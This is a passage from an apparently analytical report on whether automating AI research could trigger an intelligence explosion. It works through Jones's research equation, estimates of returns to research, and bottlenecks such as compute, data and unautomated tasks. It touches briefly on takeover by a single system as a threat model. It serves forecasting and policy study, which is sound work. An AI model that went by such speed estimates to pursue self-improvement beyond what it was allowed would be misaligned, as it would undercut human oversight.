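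One of Yudkowsky's main sources of evidence was human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection enlarged them in small steps over a few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection would have stopped favouring bigger brains if each enlargement had brought much less benefit than the last. He inferred that returns did not diminish sharply over this range.

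This argument makes ingenious use of very little data, but it isn't enough to establish that an intelligence explosion would occur. The evolutionary record suggests that bigger brains continued to give a net gain in surviving offspring. It provides little evidence about how hard it is for a mind to design a better mind, because apes didn't design their own brains. People also owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which accumulates across many brains. Yudkowsky knew that the argument was incomplete and proposed formal models of the returns on improving intelligence as the next step.

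Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky about this at length in 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson expected growth to speed up, and in a later book about an economy run by emulated human minds, he estimated that output would double every month or so. But he doubted that one project could outpace the rest. Farming and industry both greatly accelerated growth without allowing a single village or factory to take over the world. In his view, progress comes from a great many mostly small innovations, made in different places and useful mainly in combination. A project that wants better chips, data or tools usually does best to buy them, and its own ideas leak out to others, so the feedback loop runs through the whole economy.

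Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to rewrite its own design could keep the gains to itself, just as humans did not share the improvements in their brains with chimpanzees. The disagreement is partly about whether AI research is more like trade between firms or competition between species.

Recent AI research fits Hanson's description fairly well. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models depend on residual connections, a way of wiring neural networks that came from computer vision research, and that OpenAI often builds on academic work. But these examples come from research done by people, and a company with millions of automated researchers would have less need of outside ideas and could publish fewer of its own.

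The size of the returns doesn't settle this dispute. Returns could be high enough for an explosion in which ten companies take part, and then Hanson would be right about who benefits and Yudkowsky about the speed. The argument about a sudden takeover by one system holds only if Yudkowsky is right about both.

### Jones's equation

Economists had already written down a model that could express all of this. In 1995 Charles Jones was trying to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers grew exponentially. His equation is

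dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A was the productivity of the economy, but in models of AI progress it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive researchers are. The exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ describes how research output grows as more people work at the same time. Researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is normally at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their total output by about 52 per cent (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52).

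The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.4, the same researchers improve efficiency about 24 per cent more slowly each time efficiency doubles. If β is above zero and the number of human researchers stays constant, growth slows for ever.

Automation changes this because better software adds researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. If efficiency doubles, so that each system needs half the compute to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

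dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form dA/dt = kA^n, with the growth exponent n = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if n is 1 and has a vertical asymptote if n is greater than 1. And n is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that

r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When efficiency doubles, the research workforce also doubles, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

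In Bostrom's terms, with λ equal to 1, optimization power is L and recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β−1). If β is 2/3, recalcitrance falls as A rises, even though ideas are getting harder to find, because Bostrom's formula uses absolute gains in A and β concerns percentage gains. Each doubling of A takes 59 per cent more work than the last, but it also adds twice as much to A, and twice as many researchers are working on it. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to show that there will be no explosion.

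Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the previous one. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers, the second takes one and a half months, the third takes a little over one, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The two cases correspond to values of r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

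The results depend heavily on the substitution L = CA. Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes a labour explosion, with ever more researchers of the same ability, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the labour version as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could always choose to make themselves smarter instead. Chan and colleagues show that the same equation results if all improvements go into smarter systems, but only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. A growing number of researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may also run short of compute for experiments.

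### Why r does not fix the speed

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Write g₀ for the growth rate of efficiency at the moment when AI takes over all the research. Solving the equation gives the growth rate at any later time t:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ−β) g₀ t)

The pace is ten times the original when the denominator has fallen to 0.1, which happens at

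t = 0.9 / ((λ−β) g₀)

Suppose efficiency initially triples every year, so that g₀ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and consider two cases in which r is 1.5. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ − β is 0.2, and the pace reaches ten times its initial value after 0.9 / (0.2 × 1.10) ≈ 4.1 years. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, λ − β is 1/3, and it takes about 2.5 years. The table also includes the values that Chan and colleagues use, with the same starting pace.

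| λ | β | r | λ − β | Time to tenfold pace | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.5 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 2.1 years | about 370-fold |

The last row has the lowest r and the fastest acceleration, so a higher estimate of r does not necessarily imply a faster explosion.

The right-hand column matters because efficiency can't improve forever. If software on fixed hardware could become only 10,000 times more efficient than the first fully automated research systems, progress would never reach a tenfold pace in the first row but would in the other two. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches its limits, reaching zero at the limit. They see no reason to think this limit lies just above the first such systems, since humans are only the first animals on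 Earth intelligent enough to do science, and developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a person's brain uses while growing up. These arguments make some room for improvement likely but don't establish how much.

Chan and colleagues arrive at a tenfold pace after about a year and a half. They average λ and β over three fields of AI research to get 1.40 and 1.01. With a difference of 0.39, every doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. A tenfold pace takes log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates for training efficiency:

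4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that originally took a year would take about five weeks. This differs from the table partly because the starting pace is faster. Doubling every 4.5 months is more than sixfold growth a year, about twice the growth factor used in the table.

The value of λ is harder to accept. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their immediate output by 2.6, which means they would help one another more than they get in one another's way. That could happen in a young field, but it contradicts the usual reading of Jones's equation, in which crowding keeps λ at 1 or below. If r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 37 months with λ at 0.6. The evidence for r would be the same in all three cases, but governments would have twice as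 long to respond with λ at 0.6 as with λ at 1.40.

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches ten times its original pace after 17 months. By then there have been 8.5 doublings, which would have taken a little over three years at the original pace, so the world is less than two years ahead of the old trend. If the model still held, progress over the following few months would be extraordinary.

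The calculation may also assume too slow a starting pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands, so full automation might begin with a jump in the pace of progress. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the doubling time for efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month, Chan and colleagues' exponents imply that progress would accelerate a further tenfold in under four months.

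After such a jump, software could still improve dramatically before progress fizzles out. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit less than a year, and then progress slows considerably. If r were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An r below 1 rules out runaway acceleration but still allows one very fast year, which might be enough for an argument that depends on institutions having too little time to react.

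### How researchers estimate r

The simplest method is to divide one growth rate by another. If research labour and efficiency both grow exponentially, Jones's equation can hold only if the growth in labour just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas:

λ g_L = β g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

If efficiency grows 30 per cent a year while the number of researchers grows 20 per cent a year, r is 1.5. Over a long period of steady growth, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

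The best-known estimate of r is for the whole American economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared growth in productivity with growth in research spending, adjusted for researchers' wages. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods, put annual growth from 1948 to 2014 at 1.41 per cent for productivity and 5.15 per cent for research, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate is about 0.32, assuming that λ is 1. Both figures are far below the threshold.

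Erdil and colleagues then fitted a statistical version of Jones's equation, which allows for random variation in how productive research is, to the same data. They got an r of about 0.25, close to the earlier figures, but also found very little reason in the data to believe that research, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, affected productivity at all. They could not reject a λ of zero. Productivity and research both rose so steadily (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues' result is fairly secure if research did drive productivity, but support for that assumption has to come from outside these data.

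Better data exist for at least one piece of software, Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013, testing each change on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests as the research input and converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency. Efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and testing 23 per cent, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 2.4. The full statistical model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The cruder method therefore implies an explosion, while the better estimate implies a fizzle but isn't significantly below 1. The better estimate also assumes that testing caused progress, but people may have tested more when the work looked promising.

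For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They combined it with the number of people who had published on the subject and with deliberately vague prior assumptions about the parameters. The table gives their results, along with figures from Ho and Whitfill and from Eth and Davidson.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
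| US economy | 0.25 | not given | Erdil and colleagues |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | not given | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | about 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
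| Computer hardware | about 5 to 7 | not given | Eth and Davidson |

Linear programming finds the best plan under simple constraints, and a SAT solver checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and the estimate is of how much experience it needs.

A field can have a high r and still progress slowly. Algorithms for linear programming took more than six years to double in efficiency, while those for computer vision took nine months. The two fields have fairly close values of r because the number of people working on linear programming also grew slowly.

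The intervals for λ and β separately are much wider than those for r. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. Changing λ moved the result of the tenfold-pace calculation from 17 months to 37, and a single average growth rate does little to narrow its range.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant of the three fields, so this result is probably the strongest piece of evidence that returns are high enough for an explosion. But the lower end of that interval is only just above 1, and they measured research input by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields and much of the work that companies do in private.

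They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3, while the efficiency of training language models grew at 1.1. If compute counts for about two thirds of research input, total input grew at about 1.15, and the ratio comes to

1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This estimate of r is just under 1, whereas counting papers gave 1.9 for the same technology. The lower figure may be an underestimate because outside research also contributes to OpenAI's progress. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if compute for experiments stayed fixed while automated labour grew, all their estimates could fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

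Other problems could bias the estimates upwards or downwards. Chan and colleagues note that all the existing estimates for AI measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running them, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both. The estimates also come from a period in which compute grew very fast. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. If researchers found many such improvements only because growing compute made them worthwhile, r would be lower on fixed hardware. The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main stage of training and count a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones.

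Eth and Davidson try to allow for such effects by judgement. They start from Erdil and colleagues' estimates and a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, obtained by dividing a 28 per cent annual improvement by 7 per cent growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They think that improvements after training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might raise it by as much again. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4 under past conditions, which they reduce to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed. The adjustments are reasonable, but each is about as large as the distance between the estimates and the threshold, so the final range depends more on judgement than on data.

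It seems more likely than not that r for AI software has been above 1 while compute was growing rapidly. Whether it would be above 1 with fixed compute is close to an open question. Even this differs from what someone would conclude from Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, which he thinks Bostrom and others have not provided. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, some parts of the research process will hold up the rest, growth runs into physical limits, and large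 improvements in computing tend to produce much smaller improvements in intelligence.

Thorstad supports the claim about ideas with Bloom and colleagues' finding that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't support the conclusion he needs. Chip density doubled about every two years, so there were roughly 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in researchers gives an r of about 5, in line with the table's estimates for hardware. If chips could have designed their successors as well as people did, with no delays for building factories and no other inputs, progress would have accelerated enormously despite the growing difficulty.

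Thorstad's evidence shows that β is greater than zero, but progress fizzles out only if β is greater than λ. The figures for the American economy meet that condition, but they average over everything from farming to retail, and they are the ones for which Erdil and colleagues could not confirm that research had any effect. The estimates for AI software are more relevant, and most of them put λ/β above 1.

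Thorstad's point about the burden of proof holds up better. Most of the intervals for AI include values below 1, and the estimate for language models falls above or below 1 depending on which of the two measures of research input is used. The equation comes from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill warn that it may be badly wrong at the growth rates of an explosion. Anyone who claims that full automation will certainly lead to an explosion has not met Thorstad's standard. But that standard seems too high for deciding whether to prepare, because a government might sensibly plan for something with a one in three chance of happening.

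Whether diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion also depends on how the explosion is defined. Thorstad argues against one that takes intelligence far beyond the human level. Chan and colleagues use a milder definition, and by their estimate a 370-fold gain in efficiency is enough for a tenfold increase in the pace of progress. Diminishing returns could easily set in early enough to stop the first kind of explosion but too late to prevent the second.

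The estimates of r are weakest as a reply to his argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so playing strength grew only steadily while hardware grew exponentially. Similarly, a thousandfold rise in efficiency could provide a thousand times as many automated researchers without making any of them smarter. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. They also think that r might be lower if researchers measured output as intelligence, which has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, though a small gain in intelligence might be worth a great many extra researchers. Since nobody has measured how many extra researchers such a gain is worth, an r above 1 supports arguments that depend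 on a vast automated workforce much better than those that depend on a superintelligence.

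## What could slow an intelligence explosion

An estimate of r measures how much progress extra research effort brings, but research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, people for tasks AI can't yet do, and time to train each new model. In a software-driven explosion, efficiency might double every few weeks while the stock of chips hardly changes. If any of these inputs runs short, millions of automated researchers could spend much of their time waiting.

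### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed, the effect on progress would depend on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if a large enough team can make up for a lack of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or running many small ones before a large one. They are complements if ideas eventually have to be tested in large experiments, in which case more researchers would mainly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

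Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise the ratio of compute to labour when compute becomes one per cent cheaper relative to labour. The usual formula for combining the two is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Set K and L to 1 and γ to 0.5, so that F is also 1. If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort about thirtyfold, and further labour raises it further. If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort by only 98 per cent, and infinite labour would only double it.

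Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies once AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation of Jones's equation, explosive growth requires the following:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ > 1 (substitutes) | λ/β > 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1−γ)λ/β > 1 |
| σ < 1 (complements) | β < 0 |

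With substitutes (σ above 1), the condition for an explosion is that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, r has to be above 3. With complements (σ below 1), ideas would have to get easier to find as the field advances, and then even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 more or less rules out an explosion. There could still be a burst of progress before compute became the limit.

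To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from a commercial database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They then fitted this equation, in which w is the wage and p is the price of compute:

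ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

The result was a σ of 2.58, so each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58 ≈ 6). On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its largest models. They did this because results from a tiny model may not hold for a frontier one, in which case useful experiments have to grow as frontier models do. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they stretch the compute for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,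 and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Companies moved a growing share of their spending from wages to compute. Since a unit of compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, this shift suggests that compute can replace labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The shift in spending despite that increase suggests that companies couldn't do without the experiments.

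Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training each year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that their estimate for the version using that number could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of R&D compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The version with raw compute rests on better data, but its σ fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices. Adding training compute to the equation also changed this estimate noticeably, when it should have stayed about the same.

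Using either number to predict an explosion is also problematic because compute per employee generally rose in these companies. In an explosion, compute per researcher would fall sharply, and nobody has observed a company with a thousand times more researchers and the same number of chips.

The best reply to the worry about experiments is that researchers can learn from small ones. If a training run a thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit but doesn't remove it. To avoid the limit, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Chan and colleagues point out that people can already extrapolate from very small scales and could plausibly find better ways to do it. They conclude that the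 evidence is mixed, which seems right.

### The scale of training

How much researchers can learn from small experiments depends on the kind of improvement they are looking for. Some changes save the same fraction of compute at every scale, while others save more as models get bigger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which kind accounted for past progress. An earlier analysis of hundreds of language models had concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

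Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before the transformer. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

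They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. For both designs, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of training compute, C. The exponent is −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two errors equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

C_LSTM / C_transformer ∝ C_transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_transformer^0.39

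Every tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, which is where the trend in training compute for notable models stood in 2023, though the very top models used more. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling, was worth another 3.7. The remaining improvements added 2.6:

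352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The unrounded total is 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from the two changes that depend on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The small-scale figure matches a 76-fold gain over eleven years, but the frontier figure in the current version of the paper is 2.1-fold.

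The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation goes up to tens of thousands of times the compute such a model needs. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The analysis also ends in 2023 and leaves out the reasoning models and reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since then.

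The finding challenges an assumption in most of the models in the previous section. They multiply efficiency by compute, so making algorithms ten times better has the same effect as using ten times as many chips, and efficiency can keep growing even if the number of chips is fixed. But if many algorithms help only at large scale, some of the measured growth in efficiency comes from growth in compute. In the worst case, efficiency on fixed compute would grow at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. That would cut the growth rate by more than half (ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44), and r would fall in the same proportion if research effort grew at the same pace. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models would drop from 1.9 to about 0.8.

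That worst case is probably too pessimistic, because an explosion would begin with today's data centres, which are already large enough to benefit immediately from methods that work well at scale. Someone in 2012 with the computers of 2023 would have got the whole 352-fold gain by switching from LSTMs to transformers, with no further growth in compute. The important question is whether researchers would discover such methods while compute stood still.

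Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute would hinder the discovery of better methods as well as their use, because a method that eventually transforms the field may look unremarkable in a small test. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which research needs near-frontier experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues' own work suggests a way around the problem. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing slopes across small models, using eight graphics processors for three days. Automated researchers could test thousands of candidate designs the same way. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew which design would win, and a slope measured on tiny models might not hold at larger scales for a new design.

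A measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older models the researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of modern models of increasing size, all built to the same design, and measure their efficiency against older designs. Compared with LSTMs, the series improves by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it remains twice as efficient throughout. A forecaster who used the comparison with LSTMs could project decades of rapid algorithmic progress from models whose design never changed.

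If this account is right, scale-dependent algorithms make an intelligence explosion on fixed compute less likely, but they increase the advantage of companies with the most compute. A small developer who copies the leader's methods benefits less from them, which makes it somewhat harder for small groups to misuse AI and somewhat easier for the leader to keep a large lead.

### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but people may have little to demonstrate to a system that outperforms them.

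In mathematics and programming, developers have found a substitute for scarce data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the results. Much of AI research suits this method, since an AI agent can change a training program and quickly measure whether it works better. Biology suits it less well, because feedback may come from slow, noisy laboratory experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an argument that most algorithmic progress has made better use of existing data. If so, an intelligence explosion would relieve part of the data shortage it creates.

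A lack of data is therefore more likely to limit an intelligence explosion to some tasks than to prevent one. Ord says that even unlimited compute might not make current designs good at tasks where no program can reliably score the answers. Systems could become superhuman at designing algorithms and breaking into computers while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. Like any narrow acceleration, this would weaken the argument about gradual disempowerment much more than the argument about misuse.

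### Tasks that AI cannot do

Jones's equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this example to criticise the equation, and instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do until AI improves. People can then concentrate on those tasks, but they still limit what the automated workforce can achieve:

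maximum research capacity = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how much automation can multiply research capacity if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited.

| Share of tasks automated | Limit if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Limit with the paper's value (σ = 0.61) |
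|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | about 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | about 130,000-fold |

A single task that is hard to automate can limit overall progress if nothing else makes up for it. But that limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so an explosion could happen before every task is automated. It would require the share of automated tasks to grow quickly enough. Efficiency would also have to grow quickly enough, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips would be spread more thinly as more tasks are automated.

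The paper uses the growth of METR's time horizon and the distribution of how long research and software tasks take people to estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks. It expresses both requirements as ratios that, like r, must exceed 1. The ratio is 3.45 for the spread of automation (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them.

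In this model, slow growth in efficiency seems a more serious obstacle to an explosion than unautomated tasks, which are perhaps the most intuitive objection. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency growth is also the quantity that Gundlach and colleagues' results make hardest to estimate. The 49 per cent leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it is better read as the chance that automated labour could take over from human labour than as the chance of an explosion. The model also assumes that automation continues to spread in the same way as technology improves, but the last few tasks could be much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

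Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit within the technology itself. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency, A, follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes start out using equal resources and AI improves only one of them, even perfecting that process only doubles overall efficiency. AI is expected to help most where improvements are easy to check, as in making existing software run faster. Some of these improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The result would be a temporary burst of faster progress, which might look very much like the start of an intelligence explosion while it was happening.

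In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones generalises the point to fields from cancer treatment to software design. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. AI can therefore perform impressively on one task but have only a small effect on the field.

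*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed reply to worries about bottlenecks. It models several fields of research, each of which can raise the productivity of the others. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up work on software. The model also lets economic growth finance further research. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for accelerating growth using a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in one field speeds up when the technology of another field, or its own, improves by one per cent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

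Here is an example with invented numbers for two fields:

M = [0.8, 0.3; 0.3, 0.8]

Each of the two fields has an effect of 0.8 on itself, which is below the threshold of 1, so neither would accelerate alone. Each also has an effect of 0.3 on the other, which makes the largest eigenvalue 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so together they would accelerate. An estimate for software alone can therefore miss an explosion that depends on feedback between several fields, although loops that involve building factories will be slower than loops that involve only code.

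In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. This agrees with *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, even though that model has no other sectors and no full automation.

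The reply refutes the claim that one unautomated task must always stop an explosion, but it doesn't show that automation will spread fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

### Time and vertical asymptotes

Even with unlimited chips, data and researchers, each new AI system would take some time to build. Ord examines what this implies for models in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date. In the previous section, this happened whenever progress followed dA/dt = kA^n with n above 1. Ord asks whether the result depends on the choice of a power, and starts from a general function:

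dA/dt = f(A)

If A is rising at a rate of f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time to go from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If A grows at a rate f(A) that stays positive, it reaches infinity in finite time if the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value A₀ to infinity is finite. When f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, so A reaches infinity after a time of 1/A₀. When f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, and A grows exponentially forever.

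The interesting case lies in between. Suppose that

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate of A is then log A, which rises without limit as A rises. A therefore eventually overtakes every exponential, since an exponential has a constant growth rate. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which goes to infinity, although extremely slowly. So A never reaches infinity at any finite date. The exact solution is

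A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

This means A squares itself at regular intervals. If it starts at 10 and squares every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. Ord suggests that the number of automated researchers might contribute the factor A, while each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, which could contribute the factor log A. He admits that this requires a rather special function, and that a little duplicated work or growing difficulty could easily prevent this growth.

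The length of a generation makes such growth much less special. Generation time is the time one AI system takes to produce its improved successor and put it to work. Differential equations implicitly set it to zero, because every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one. Ord replaces them with steps:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

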